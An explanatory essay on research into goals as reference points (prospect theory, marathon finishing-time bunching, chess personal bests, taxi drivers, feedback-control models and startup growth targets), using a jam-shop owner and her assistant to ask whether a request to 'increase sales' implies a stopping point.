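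### Sally, Trish and the sit-ups

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory, which holds that people judge an outcome by comparing it with a *reference point*. Anything better feels like a gain and anything worse feels like a loss. Collins's *Reference dependence* lists several possible reference points, including what a person has now, what they recently had, what they expect and what they are aiming for. Someone who expected a 10 percent pay rise, for example, may experience a 5 percent rise as a loss.

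Heath, Larrick and Wu (1999), in *Goals as Reference Points*, argued that people judge their results by comparing them with their goals. They tested the idea partly with short stories about imaginary people. In one, Sally and Trish usually do 25 sit-ups. One day Sally aims for 31 and Trish for 39, and both stop, worn out, at 35. Both have beaten their usual number by 10, but Sally is four past her goal and Trish is four short. If goals are reference points, Sally should be pleased and Trish disappointed.

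Heath and colleagues argued that two other features of Kahneman and Tversky's theory also apply to goals. One is *loss aversion*, which means that falling short of a goal by some amount feels worse than exceeding it by the same amount feels good. The other is *diminishing sensitivity*, which means that one more unit matters less the further someone is from the goal, in either direction. An assistant with a target of 1,200 jars should therefore care more about getting from 1,190 to 1,200 than from 1,010 to 1,020, and more about the 1,201st jar than the 1,300th.

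*Revisiting "Goals as Reference Points"* (Au and Feldman, 2024) repeated and extended the studies. The entry *Goals as Reference Points* in FORRT's online record of replications lists the attempt as successful. Au and Feldman found strong support for the idea that people are more willing to exert effort for a near goal than for a distant one, and that closer subgoals make the overall goal easier to reach. Diminishing sensitivity predicts this, but the result concerns people still working towards a goal and doesn't show what they do after reaching it.

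### Who stops exactly at the target?

A simple version of the theory keeps loss aversion and leaves out diminishing sensitivity. Let *x* be the number of jars sold above the target, so that *x* is negative below it. The value of the result to the assistant, in dollars, is

v(x) = 2x if x is below 0, and v(x) = x if x is 0 or more

One more jar is worth $2 to the assistant below the target and $1 above it. If the effort of selling a jar is equivalent to losing $1.50, the assistant has a reason to sell the 1,200th jar but not the 1,201st. If the effort is equivalent to losing 80 cents, the assistant continues past the target, because each jar is still worth more than the effort. If it is equivalent to losing $2.50, another jar isn't worth selling even below the target.

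Each jar is usually harder to sell than the one before. Suppose the shop starts at 1,000 jars, and the effort needed to sell each extra jar rises at a steady rate that depends on how good the assistant is.

| Rise in effort with each extra jar | Effort for the 200th extra jar | Where the assistant stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 cents | $2.50 | 1,160 jars |
| 0.75 cents | $1.50 | 1,200 jars |
| 0.6 cents | $1.20 | 1,200 jars |
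| 0.4 cents | $0.80 | 1,250 jars |

Every assistant whose rate lies between half a cent and one cent stops at exactly 1,200. So if a thousand shops hired assistants of gradually varying skill and gave them all the same target, many assistants would end the month on the same figure. Economists call this *bunching*, and it is the main thing they look for when testing whether people have a reference point.

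The last row shows that a target doesn't stop people who find the work easy. An AI agent with the same values would sell 11,000 jars if each one cost it a hundredth of a cent more to sell than the last. Each jar past the target is worth half as much to the agent, but selling one costs so little that it would keep going.

People may also get satisfaction from reaching the target itself. The weakest assistant in the table stops at 1,160 jars because the last 40 would take about $90 worth of effort and be worth only $80. If reaching 1,200 brings an extra $15 worth of satisfaction, this assistant continues to 1,200 and stops there. So bunching at the target can appear even if no one eases off, because some people work harder than they otherwise would have.

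Higgins, Kanze and colleagues (2018) question whether losses generally matter more than gains. Their review of research on reference points, *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, concludes that people are sometimes more sensitive to positive outcomes. If each jar were worth $1 to the assistant below the target and $2 above it, 1,200 would never be the best place to stop, however much effort a jar took. Higgins and colleagues also suggest that people may use several reference points at once. An owner might dread falling below last year's sales and also hope to beat the shop across the road.

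### Nine million marathons

Marathons are a good place to look for bunching because organisers time runners precisely and hardly anyone wins money. The published version of *Reference-Dependent Preferences* (2017) uses 9,789,093 finishing times. The more detailed figures come from an earlier version by Allen, Dechow and colleagues (2014), which uses 9,524,071 finishing times and counts how many runners finished in each minute.

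In the last minute before four hours, 92,970 runners finished, compared with 71,682 in the minute after. The difference was larger in percentage terms at three hours, where 51 percent more runners finished in the minute before than in the minute after. Finishing times also bunched clearly at half-hours and slightly at many of the ten-minute marks. If runners simply ran as fast as they could, the counts would rise and fall smoothly. Allen and colleagues compared the counts with a smooth curve and estimated that the four-hour mark added about 47,000 finishers to the four minutes before it.

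Boston Marathon qualifying times seem to explain little of the bunching of finishing times just under round numbers. The race admits many of its runners on the basis of a qualifying time, but three hours hasn't been one since 1989, and leaving out runners for whom a round number would have meant qualifying made little difference. The pacesetters that some marathons provide for round-number times probably aren't the whole explanation either, because bunching also appeared in races with fewer than 200 finishers, which almost certainly had no official pacesetters.

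Many of the runners aim for round numbers. Allen and colleagues cite a survey by Aaron Sackett and colleagues at 15 large American marathons, in which 86 percent of runners had a time goal. About half of those goals were a whole or half hour, and 70 percent were a multiple of ten minutes.

Allen and colleagues studied how the bunching came about using about 868,000 races with times recorded along the way. Some runners had clearly planned for a round number from early on, while others responded near the end. On average, runners slowed by 7.9 percent over the last 2.195 kilometres compared with the first 40. Those on course to finish between 3:55 and 4:02 slowed by only 6 to 8 percent. About 35 percent of runners who were right on target for a round number sped up over the final stretch, compared with about 25 percent of all runners.

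These figures show people trying harder to reach a target, but they are much weaker evidence about whether people try less hard once a target is safe. Runners on course for 3:45 to 3:55, most of whom could expect to beat four hours comfortably, slowed by about 8 to 11 percent, but so did runners on course for 4:05 to 4:15, who had little hope of beating it. If a secure target made people coast, we might expect the faster group to have slowed more. Allen and colleagues point out that bunching can occur because people who would have missed the target push harder, or because people who would have finished well ahead of it relax. They think other research indirectly supports the first explanation.

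Runners can also change their target during the race. Among those who reached halfway on course to beat four hours by at least 15 minutes and then slowed badly, finish times still bunched slightly just under four hours. These runners could presumably no longer reach their original goal and adopted the next round number, although some may have planned a fast start.

A marathon also doesn't let runners stop once they are comfortably ahead of schedule, because they still have to reach the finish line. That kind of stopping matters most for the jam shop, where an assistant can go home after selling 1,200 jars.

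### How runners feel about their times

Bunching shows what people do near a target but not how they feel about the result. Markle, Wu, White and Sackett asked marathon runners how satisfied they were and compared the answers with the runners' own goals. According to Allen and colleagues, satisfaction followed prospect theory. Missing the goal by a given number of minutes lowered satisfaction more than beating it by the same number raised it, and each additional minute mattered less, whether runners missed or beat the goal.

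But satisfaction also jumped at the goal. Kahneman and Tversky's curve becomes steeper below the reference point but has no jump, so a runner who beats four hours by a second should feel almost the same as one who misses by a second. The jump means that runners value meeting the goal in itself. This is closer to Simon's two-valued payoff, which separates satisfactory results from unsatisfactory ones, although the runners also care how far they are from the goal.

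A runner's goal also isn't necessarily the slowest time they would be happy with. In Sackett and colleagues' survey, only about a quarter of the runners with a goal beat it, and some of the others were surely happy with their race. People often choose a target because it is hard and will make them try. Sackett and colleagues found that asking experienced runners for a goal before the race led them to set more ambitious goals and run faster. So a shop owner who picks 1,200 jars to motivate the assistant might privately be content with 1,100, or might want 2,000 and think 1,200 is the most she can ask for without sounding ridiculous.

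### Slacking after success

To find out whether people ease off after meeting a target, researchers need to keep following them. Owsley, Wu and Rowsey did this with high-school runners in the United States in *The Dynamics of Motivation in Goal Pursuit*. They collected race times from 2009 to 2019, including 2.4 million from about 600,000 boys who ran 1,600 metres. Many of these boys want to break five minutes, so the researchers compared those who had just set a season's best slightly under five minutes with those whose new best was slightly over.

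Boys who had just broken five minutes were 4 percentage points less likely to improve in their next race than boys who had just missed, and 2.8 points less likely to run it at all. The two groups had run almost the same time, so they should have had similar prospects. Over the rest of the season, the boys who had broken five minutes also ran about one fewer race for every ten boys. Owsley and colleagues call this "slacking after success" and found that it didn't persist.

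Part of the difference in race times could have a cause other than reduced effort. If a boy runs 4:59 only because he strained to break five minutes, that time is unusually good for him, and he will find it harder to beat even if he trains just as much afterwards. This explains less easily why the successful boys skipped more races, so the drop in their participation, though less than three percentage points, is better evidence of reduced effort.

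*Round Numbers as Goals* (Pope and Simonsohn, 2011) found a similar pattern among American students, who were more likely to retake the SAT, a college admissions test, if they had scored just below a round number than just above one. But colleges see these scores, and students might reasonably think a round number looks better to colleges. As Allen and colleagues point out, the students may have been responding to a practical reward as well as a private target.

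### Chess players who quit while they are ahead

Anderson and Green (2018), in *Personal bests as reference points*, studied a free chess website where every player has a rating that goes up after a win and down after a loss. Each player's page shows their highest rating so far. The data cover 133 million games and 70,000 players, who set 284,000 new personal bests.

Anderson and Green counted a player as quitting if they didn't start another game within an hour. Among players who had just won a game, they compared those who reached a new personal best with those who remained slightly short of one. The chance of quitting was 4.5 percentage points higher after a new best, an increase of about 20 percent, but about 74 percent of players who reached a new best still started another game within an hour. Among those who quit, the typical break was 816 minutes for players one point past their old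 best and 752 minutes for players one point short.

The effect was larger, relative to how often people normally quit, among players who usually went straight from one game to the next. It was smaller when the previous best was fewer than 20 games old, presumably because beating it meant less. *Personal bests and gender* (2024), a study of 22 million official games, found that men and women differed greatly in how well they played and whether they kept competing around their personal bests.

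Players who kept playing after setting a personal best showed no loss of effort. Anderson and Green estimated effort by comparing how often players won with how often their ratings predicted they would. Players just short of a personal best won about 1 percentage point more often than the general trend suggested. They did equally well just after setting one, and Anderson and Green think they were probably chasing the next. Similarly, *Goals as Reference Points: Empirical Evidence from a Virtual Reward System* reports that active members of an online community were more likely to make the next badge their goal than a more remote one.

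Chess players also have a reason to quit that an assistant selling jam doesn't, because another game might lower the rating they have just achieved. In Anderson and Green's model, players get a fixed bonus for being above their old best, and can lose it by playing on. A player who has the bonus therefore needs to enjoy chess more than someone just below the line to think another game worthwhile. That player might stop despite badly wanting a higher rating. An assistant that has sold 1,200 jars can't lose those sales by trying to sell more. A closer comparison would be a shop that could lose existing customers if its next big order went wrong.

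### Taxi drivers on good days and bad days

Unlike runners and hobby chess players, taxi drivers work for a living, but in 1997 Colin Camerer and colleagues argued that drivers also work towards a target, an amount of money they want to make each day. Suppose a driver aims for $240. On a slow day, at $24 an hour, this takes 10 hours. On a busy day, at $30 an hour, it takes eight, so the driver goes home early just when driving pays best. Working eight hours on the slow day and 10 on the busy one would have earned the driver $492 for the same 18 hours, instead of $480.

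If drivers behave like this, they work less when they can earn more per hour, contrary to what standard economic theory predicts for a change that lasts only a day. Economists have disagreed ever since about whether drivers do this. Allen and colleagues summarise Henry Farber's work of 2005 and 2008 as sceptical, and work by Ashenfelter, Doran and Schaller in 2010 and by Crawford and Meng in 2011 as supporting the idea that drivers work to targets.

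Researchers can't observe a driver's target, which may vary between drivers and from day to day. Allen and colleagues consider this the main difficulty, and chose marathons partly because round-number finishing times avoid it. Researchers also calculate hourly earnings by dividing the day's takings by the hours worked, so errors in the recorded hours can make drivers seem to work less when they earn more per hour. If a driver takes $240 in 10 hours but the records show only eight, the driver will seem to have earned $30 an hour and gone home early. A driver who stops after 10 hours may also be tired, rather than have met a target.

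Even if drivers do have daily targets, they go back to work the next morning. A driver who always stops at $240 considers that enough for one day, but we learn little from this about how much the driver wants to earn in a year. The jam shop's target also resets. The owner wants 1,200 jars every month, so an assistant who eases off on the 24th has to start again on the 1st.

### What a sales quota pays for

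Salespeople often have a quota, a level of sales they must reach in a given period to earn a bonus or a higher commission rate. Suppose the jam shop pays the assistant $300 for reaching 1,200 jars in a month and nothing for selling more. On the 30th, when the assistant has sold 1,210 jars, a café offers to buy 50 more. The assistant asks the café to wait two days so that the order counts towards next month. In the records, sales will stop just past the quota, much as they would if the assistant had stopped working after reaching it.

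The assistant in this example may not care about the number 1,200. If the scheme paid $1 for every jar, with no quota, the apparent satisfaction might disappear. If the owner also tends to raise the quota whenever someone beats it, the assistant has another reason to hold sales back. In Allen and colleagues' model, a cash bonus for reaching a goal has a similar effect on behaviour to the private satisfaction of reaching it. So when effort falls after a quota is met, someone who sees only the sales figures can't tell how much of the fall comes from the pay scheme.

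We can infer even less about the owner from the quota. She might have chosen 1,200 because the kitchen can't make more, in which case she is glad when the assistant stops. Or it might be the minimum for keeping the job, and she would be furious about the café because she was hoping for every sale the assistant could get.

### Effort that earns nothing

Laboratory experiments can separate the motivating effect of a target from that of money. In *Quantifying the psychological value of goal achievement*, 81 psychology students played a game with two goals, such as getting at least 10 blue points and at least 10 green points. Each choice gave them an 80 percent chance of progress on one colour and a 20 percent chance on the other. Concentrating on the colour that was further behind gave a student a better chance of reaching both goals but also a greater risk of reaching neither.

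One group of students could earn $10 for reaching either one goal or both, so they could earn the most by securing whichever goal was easier. But they risked that money to pursue a second goal that paid nothing extra, choosing as if reaching one goal was worth only about 60 percent as much as reaching both. In a version where students started with enough points and had to avoid losing them, the figure was about 40 percent.

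An employee may work hard to reach a target that the employer chose carelessly. If the employer asks for 1,200 sales because it sounds like a proper number, when 1,150 would have been enough, the employee may still give up an evening to make the last 50.

Some people keep up their effort even when they have nothing more to gain from the task. *Modeling Dynamic Allocation of Effort in a Sequential Task Using Discounting Models* describes a number-sorting task in which a quarter of the participants kept choosing to work when it earned them no extra money. Participants said afterwards that they found the task interesting, wanted to stay in practice, or preferred sorting numbers to sitting and waiting. These were their own reasons for continuing, so their extra effort doesn't show that the experimenter wanted more numbers sorted.

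### The owner's target and the assistant's effort

The runners and chess players were mostly pursuing their own goals, so each was both principal and agent. Like the students who stopped working out sums, they may still have wanted more when they eased off. A boy who skips his next race after running 4:59 would presumably be delighted to run 4:50 if he could do it without training. His absence shows that breaking five minutes mattered to him and that he would give up less to run ten seconds faster, but not that he wanted to run no faster than 4:59.

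In the shop, the assistant bears the tiredness of selling the 1,201st jar, but the owner gets most of the $3. If the assistant slows down at 1,200, we learn about the assistant's tiredness, pay and perhaps pride in reaching a number. To learn whether the owner wanted more, we would have to look at what she does when sales pass 1,200, such as whether she thanks the assistant or asks why the last week was so quiet.

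The research does give an assistant a reason to take an owner's stated figure seriously. If owners feel about sales as runners feel about their times, the jars that bring the shop up to 1,200 matter more to the owner than the ones after it, so it would make little sense to risk missing 1,200 for a small chance of 1,500. But the later jars can still be worth selling, especially if an AI agent can sell them at almost no cost.

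An owner who says only "increase sales" hasn't given the assistant a target to stop at. She may still have one in mind, since marathon runners choose goals like four hours without being told to, and a shop owner could just as easily choose a round number of jars. But about one in seven runners in Sackett and colleagues' survey had no goal for their time, even though they had paid to enter and trained for months.

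## Do goals work like a thermostat setting?

A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating off when the room reaches 20 and on again when it gets colder. If an owner's target of 1,200 jars works the same way, "increase sales" means "bring sales up to 1,200 and hold them there". Some psychologists think much of human action works like this. Their theory explains a good deal about how people divide their effort between goals, but it fits the shop owner badly in one respect, because owners rarely complain that sales are too high in the way they might complain that a room is too warm.

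### Sense, compare, act

Engineers call the thermostat's mechanism a negative feedback loop. Rasmussen, Wrosch and colleagues (2006), in *Self-Regulation Processes and Health*, describe its four parts. A sensor measures the current state, a reference value (the *setpoint*) gives the desired state, a comparator finds the gap between them, and an output changes to narrow the gap. Then the sensor measures again.

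Suppose the assistant in the jam shop has a setpoint of 1,200 jars and each month does enough extra selling to close half the gap:

next month's sales = this month's sales + 0.5 × (1,200 − this month's sales)

Starting from 1,000, sales rise to 1,100, then 1,150, then 1,175. The assistant adds fewer jars each month because the gap is shrinking. If a rival then opens across the road and sales fall by 75 jars, the gap widens to 100 and the assistant starts selling harder again without a new instruction from the owner.

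The theory also includes a loop that widens a gap, which Rasmussen and colleagues use to explain avoidance. An owner who dreads bankruptcy might say "increase sales" to get as far away from it as possible, and no level of sales would switch that loop off. But Rasmussen and colleagues point out that people who are avoiding one thing often start approaching another, and a gap-reducing loop takes over. The owner might then aim for three months' rent in the bank.

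### Goals that set other goals

Someone has to choose a thermostat's target temperature. In a 1973 article in *Science*, William Powers proposed that people contain hierarchies of feedback systems, in which the output of a higher system is the target, or reference level, for a lower one. From the early 1980s the psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier developed this into a general account of how people regulate their behaviour. Someone who wants to be healthy, for example, may set a goal of exercising every day, which leads to the goal of jogging for an hour this morning.

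Suppose the jam shop's owner needs a profit of $3,600 a month. At a profit of $3 a jar, she has to sell 1,200 jars. If sugar gets more expensive and the profit on each jar falls to $2.88, she needs to sell 1,250. If glass gets cheaper and the profit rises to $3.20, she needs to sell only 1,125. Her sales target changes each time, though she still wants the same monthly profit. Schmidtz's chain from wardrobe to career has the same structure, but Powers's theory adds that the higher goal keeps adjusting the lower one as conditions change.

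### Why people ease off when they are ahead

Carver and Scheier add a second loop, which monitors how quickly the first one is closing its gap. People feel good when progress is faster than necessary and bad when it is too slow.

Suppose the assistant has ten weeks to add 200 jars to monthly sales, or 20 a week. If the first week adds only five, the assistant feels bad and tries harder. If it adds 35, the assistant feels good and eases off, even though sales are at 1,035 jars, well short of 1,200. Carver and Scheier call this *coasting*, and it leaves time for the shop's neglected accounts. People coast because they are ahead of schedule, unlike the runners and chess players, who eased off after reaching a target.

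Coasting when ahead on a goal is less intuitive than trying harder when behind. *Cybernetic Control Processes and the Self-Regulation of Behavior*, a chapter on the theory, presents coasting as one of two predictions that differ substantially from those of other theories. Carver thought coasting would lead people to satisfice across their goals as a group, even though it isn't the best policy for the goal they are ahead on.

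In *Pushing and Coasting in Dynamic Goal Pursuit*, Fulford, Johnson and colleagues (2010) tested the prediction on 24 people in daily life. Each participant chose three goals, such as eating two healthy meals a day or spending two hours a day on a work project. Three times a day for 21 days, they rated from 0 to 4 how much effort they had put into each goal since the last report, how much closer they had come to it, and how much closer they expected to get by the next report. The researchers compared each period's progress with what the participant had expected, then checked whether effort rose or fell in the next period.

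Effort fell by 0.34 points on average for each point by which progress exceeded expectations, and rose by 0.25 for each point by which it fell short. So a participant who expected to get "a little closer" to a goal and got "a lot closer", a difference of two points, would typically cut their effort by about two-thirds of a point.

Half the participants had bipolar disorder in remission. Fulford and colleagues suspected that people with the disorder ease off less after a success, and that this might help bring on mania. Both groups coasted, but the people with bipolar disorder cut their effort by 0.19 for each point of unexpected progress, compared with 0.50 for the others.

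The study was small, and the participants rated their own effort. Some of the apparent coasting could also come from the way it was calculated. For example, someone with a free morning might work unusually hard, get further than expected, and return to their normal effort in the afternoon. Their effort would drop after unexpectedly good progress even if the progress didn't cause the drop.

Other research has found similar patterns, with qualifications. *Dynamics of multiple-goal pursuit* (Louro, Pieters and Zeelenberg, 2007) reports three studies in which people who felt good about their progress and were close to a goal tended to reduce their effort and turn to another goal. When people were further away, the same feelings could increase their effort. Seo and Patall, who tracked college students' feelings and effort every day, also describe coasting in an article for the Society for Personality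 and Social Psychology, but they note that students who feel more positive about their subject are more likely to study.

An assistant who eases off at 1,035 jars of jam does so because the accounts have become more urgent, not because 1,035 jars seems like enough. If sales slow down, the jam will become urgent again.

### When one more drink is a punishment

Unlike a thermostat, which has only one response to a cold room, a thirsty animal has to learn where to find water. Reinforcement learning, the theory of how animals and machines learn which actions bring rewards, explains this learning but normally takes the reward as given. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) combines it with the thermostat model by defining reward as a reduction in distance from a setpoint.

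Let *h* be the amount of water in an animal's body and *h\** the setpoint. The animal's *drive*, D(h), increases with the distance between them. If a drink adds an amount *k*, its reward is

r = D(h) − D(h + k)

Keramati and Gutkin leave the exact shape of the drive function adjustable. One version that meets their conditions uses the square of the distance, so D(h) = (h\* − h)². With a setpoint of 10 units, the reward from drinking one more unit is:

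| Water before the drink | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 12 | 4 | 9 | −5 |

The same amount of water is very rewarding to a thirsty animal, slightly rewarding to one that has nearly had enough, and punishing to one at or above its setpoint.

The reward also depends on the animal's other needs. With two needs, the corresponding drive is the square root of (thirst gap⁴ + hunger gap⁴). The drink in the first row is worth 7 to an animal that isn't hungry, but only about 2.3 to one that is six units short of food. Similarly, an owner whose roof is leaking may care less than usual about selling another jar.

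An animal that maximizes this reward doesn't maximize water. Keramati and Gutkin prove that maximizing total reward is equivalent to minimizing deviations from the setpoint, provided that the animal gives later rewards less weight than earlier ones. Without this discounting, overshooting carries no penalty. An animal that goes straight from 6 units to 10 and stays there gets a reward of 16. One that overshoots to 20 and then returns to 10 gets −84 followed by +100, which also totals 16. If the second step counts for only 90 percent as much as the first, the animal that goes straight to 10 still gets 16, but the one that overshoots gets 6.

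But animals don't always directly measure what they need. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin model, thirsty animals learned to peck at a key that delivered water to their mouths, and pecked less as they became less thirsty. Other animals received the same amount of water straight into the stomach when they pecked, and never developed the habit. Keramati and Gutkin think that animals estimate how much a drink will help from its taste and feel. This would also explain why animals seek out saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories. A shop owner who is pleased by every new follower makes a similar mistake if the followers never buy jam.

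### A floor instead of a setpoint

If 1,200 jars is a setpoint, selling 1,300 is as bad as selling 1,100. The assistant should then turn away a hotel that calls to order more at full price, which hardly any owner would want.

A *floor* fits this owner better. It works like a setpoint from below, but nothing above it counts as a deviation:

D(h) = (h\* − h)² when h is below h\*, and 0 otherwise

Each extra jar brings some reward up to 1,200. After that, an extra jar brings neither reward nor punishment, so the assistant has no reason to refuse the hotel.

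Even treating a goal as a minimum may understate how much people like exceeding it. *The Influence and Value of Standards in Goal Pursuit* (Schiavone, 2022) reports experiments in which 404 people imagined trying to walk at least 10,000 steps a day and rated how successful totals between 5,450 and 14,550 would be. If the goal worked like a thermostat setting, those two extremes would seem equally bad, because each is 4,550 steps from the target. Instead, ratings rose most steeply near 10,000 and changed less further away. A later study found this pattern for seven of ten goals, but not for saving money, perhaps the closest of the ten to increasing sales.

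In *Goal Theory vs. Control Theory* (1991), the psychologist Edwin Locke similarly concludes that people who just meet a goal are at least minimally satisfied, and people who exceed it are more satisfied still. If owners feel this way, their 1,201st jar is worth a little more than nothing, as in the simple model of assistants with a sales target.

Some business goals have a setpoint. If a jam shop keeps too few jars in stock, customers go home empty-handed, and if it keeps too many, the jam goes stale. The owner would more naturally say "keep about 300 jars in stock" than "increase stock".

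Powers's theory suggests telling the two kinds of goal apart by looking at which changes a person corrects. An owner who acts when sales drop to 1,100 but does nothing when they climb to 1,300 has a floor. Steady sales alone are much weaker evidence. *Re SMTM*, an online essay criticizing a thermostat theory of the brain, points out that feedback doesn't always involve comparing something with a setpoint. If the queue at the till gets so long at around 1,200 jars a month that customers leave, sales will hover near 1,200 even though nobody chose that number.

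### Reaching a level and keeping it

A thermostat keeps working after the room reaches 20 degrees, and an assistant may also have more to do after reaching 1,200 jars. Stamatogiannakis, Chattopadhyay and Chakravarti (2018), in *Attainment versus maintenance goals*, distinguish between goals to reach a better state and goals to keep a good one. Selling $100 more next month is an attainment goal, while maintaining sales is a maintenance goal. People meet the maintenance goal if sales stay the same or rise, so it too is a floor.

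The distinction helps answer the earlier objection that "increase sales" describes a standing duty, like watching the till. An owner who wants the rent covered every month needs the assistant to reach 1,200 jars and then keep sales from falling below that. The second task has no end, but it doesn't require sales to keep growing. In some months it may take no effort, and in others the assistant may have to work hard to replace the sales lost when a café closes.

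People may underestimate how hard it is to improve compared with maintaining their current level. Stamatogiannakis and colleagues asked 305 people to rate the difficulty of goals for grades, savings and tennis on a scale from 1 to 7. Each person saw either maintenance goals or improvement goals of a single size. Goals that required a very large improvement averaged 4.01, and those that required a small one averaged 2.82. People rated the small improvements as easier than maintaining the current level, although anyone who achieves the improvement has also maintained the level.

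The researchers suggest that a small gap catches people's attention and looks easy to close, whereas without a gap, people think about what could go wrong. When people compared the two kinds of goal, they correctly judged maintenance to be easier. So an owner might ask for a small increase because it sounds more manageable than "don't let sales fall", even if she would be content with either.

### Do people turn the setting up?

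Locke's main objection to the thermostat model is that it covers only half of motivation. If people mainly wanted to eliminate gaps between their goals and their performance, they could most easily do it by lowering their goals to match what they had already done, or by having no goals at all. The jam shop's owner could eliminate her gap today by deciding that 1,000 jars is plenty. People don't usually behave like this, so Locke concludes that they create gaps as well as close them.

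The psychologist Albert Bandura wrote that after people reach a standard, "they generally set a higher standard for themselves". In *Negative self-efficacy and goal effects revisited*, Bandura and Locke (2003) argue that people first create a gap by taking on a challenge and then work to close it. In their view, people who believe in their own abilities and set themselves goals are more motivated and perform better.

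Phillips, Hollenbeck and Ilgen tested the two theories against each other in *Prevalence and prediction of positive discrepancy creation*. Over several trials, participants did as many or as few problems as they liked on each of four intellectual tasks. If people only reduced gaps, their goals should have converged on their past performance. But it was "not uncommon" for participants to aim higher than they had previously scored, even after a lot of practice.

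That result alone doesn't show that success makes people raise their goals. A gap between a goal and past results can open because the goal went up or because the results were poor, and the researchers found both kinds. People solving problems in an experiment also have little else to do with their time, unlike an owner who could go home. Bandura does get some support from outside the laboratory, where most of the online chess players who set a personal best soon started another game.

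Bandura also claimed that beating a standard is more likely to raise people's ambitions than to lower their later performance. This seems to contradict the evidence on coasting, but Fulford and colleagues had participants choose their goals at the start, then measured changes in effort from one part of the day to the next. Someone can take the afternoon off after a productive morning and still set a harder goal the following month.

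Control theorists reply that a higher loop sets the new level. Perhaps the owner first asked for 1,100 jars because 1,200 seemed out of reach, and raised the target once the shop had sold 1,100. She needed $3,600 all along, so her higher goal never changed. Locke answers that this leaves the higher goals themselves unexplained. Powers held that people inherit their highest reference levels. Locke rejects this too, arguing that people are born without ideas and that human activities vary too much between individuals and cultures to come from built-in goals.

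The reply explains the jam shop better than it explains motivation in general, because the owner can often say what she wants the sales for. It can also be tested. If the profit target controls the sales target, the owner should lower the sales target when each jar becomes more profitable, and should stop raising it once she makes $3,600 a month. The prediction fails if she instead raises the target by 5 percent after every success, whatever her profits, which would bring it to about 1,955 jars after ten successes. Without such a test, a theorist could explain any increase by inventing a higher goal that required it.

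The two owners might behave identically for the first few months, so an assistant who sees only the sales targets can't tell which one they work for. Assistants can't find out by consulting their own ambitions either. An assistant may be the kind of person Bandura describes, who reaches 1,200 jars and immediately wants to try for 1,500, but the owner would have to pay for the extra sugar and the second cook.

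## When do people want growth without a stated end?

Some owners would gladly pay for the extra sugar and the second cook, and then for a second kitchen. Quality engineers, startup founders, shareholders and charity donors have argued for pursuing more without saying how much would be enough. They are the best practical counterexamples to the view that goal statements have an implied limit, although several of them want something other than the maximum.

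### Improving forever

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who taught quality control to Japanese manufacturers from 1950, condensed his advice to managers into 14 points. One of them, as listed by the University of Alberta, is to "improve constantly and forever the system of production and service". *Kaizen*, the Japanese practice of continually making small improvements to everyday work, has a similar aim.

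"Forever" means there is no level at which improvement is finished, but Deming wasn't asking for as much improvement as possible today. Suppose 5 percent of the shop's jars fail to set, and each month the cook gets rid of a fifth of the remaining failures. The rate falls to 4 percent after a month and to about 0.3 percent after a year. A cook who had to cut failures as far as possible *this month* might stop making jam altogether, since that would prevent every failure. An owner can want the cook to keep improving forever without wanting the cook to stop making jam.

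Deming also told managers to eliminate factory quotas, numerical goals and management by objective. In the version of his list in a University of Oslo handout, managers drop arbitrary targets in order to achieve continual improvement. In a reprint by the Charter for Compassion, he explains that most causes of low quality and productivity belong to the system and are beyond the workers' power. If the jam fails to set because the thermometer reads too high, the owner has to buy a new thermometer, because the cook can't fix the problem by aiming for 2 percent.

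Deming is an exception to the claim that people who want more usually have a sufficient level in mind. But he was writing about how well a process works, not how much it produces. A better thermometer keeps saving jam without using up anything more, while selling more jars keeps taking more sugar and evenings.

### Five percent a week

Paul Graham's *Startup = Growth* (2012) defines a startup as a company designed to grow fast. Graham co-founded Y Combinator, which funds and advises new companies. He considers 5 to 7 percent a week a good growth rate during its programme, 10 percent exceptional, and 1 percent a sign that the founders haven't yet worked out what they are doing. Dunn, the founding chief executive of Bonobos, still cited those figures in a 2024 *Fortune* advice column, *What Are the Best Metrics for Measuring a Startup's Potential?*

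A company that starts with 1,000 users and grows by 5 percent a week has these aims:

| Week | Users to reach | Increase that week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,050 | 50 |
| 2 | 1,103 | 53 |
| 26 | 3,556 | 169 |
| 52 | 12,643 | 602 |

Paul Graham advises startup founders to pick a weekly growth rate they think they can hit and "just" try to hit it. If they choose 7 percent and reach it, they have succeeded for that week and need to do nothing more. Each week's aim is a definite level, even though growing 5 percent a week multiplies the number of users by about 12.6 in a year.

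The founders base their weekly targets on what they think they can manage, and nobody has worked out how many users would be enough, so the targets only resemble a series of aspiration levels. Graham also calls the method "an optimization problem" and compares it to making a computer program run faster. The founders use the weekly figure to set a pace, and they would be happy to grow more.

One investor wanted founders to do more than hit a weekly growth target, and worried that they would take the figure too literally. Resolute's *Seeing Different Problems*, a reply to Graham, points out that a product can grow very quickly at first even in a very small market. Founders who hit their number every week would be satisfied and might never ask how big the market was.

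Graham writes that whatever gets a startup its target growth is "ipso facto right", but he adds in a note that this implicitly excludes trickery, such as counting inactive users as active or paying more for users than they will ever be worth. Even someone recommending growth above everything else expected readers to supply some limits themselves, though these limits apply to the means of growth and not the amount.

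Investors who spread their money across many companies have a reason to want more growth than a founder does. Graham imagines a founder with a 1 percent chance of making $100 million, which is worth $1 million on average. If somebody offered a guaranteed $500,000 instead, a founder with one company may well take it, because refusing means a 99 percent chance of getting nothing. An investor who owned 500 such companies outright would expect about five successes, worth $500 million, compared with $250 million from accepting every offer. Graham accepts that the first million is worth more to most people than later ones, but investors with many companies can largely ignore that when they judge a single one. "Grow as fast as you can" may therefore be what the investors want, even when the founder would settle for less.

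Most owners aren't in this position. Graham estimates that only a tiny fraction of new companies are startups. Most are businesses like restaurants and barbershops, which serve people in person and can't grow fast because few customers will travel far to reach them. The jam shop is one of these businesses. Its owner might still want to grow without limit, but she has no investors who need her to.

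### Where a series of targets leads

One objection to the bounded reading is that an endless series of bounded targets ends up in the same place as maximization. Suppose two companies start with 1,000 users each, in a market of 1 million people. One aims for 5 percent growth a week and does no more. The other grows as fast as it can, which is 8 percent a week. After a year, the first has about 12,600 users and the second about 54,700. But the second reaches the whole market after 90 weeks and the first after 142, so by the fourth year they have the same number of users.

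The objection is right about where the series leads if nobody ends it. Growth can't continue forever. At 5 percent a week, 1,000 users would become more than 8 billion in a little over six years. Graham expects every successful startup to slow down as it reaches the limits of its market and its own organization.

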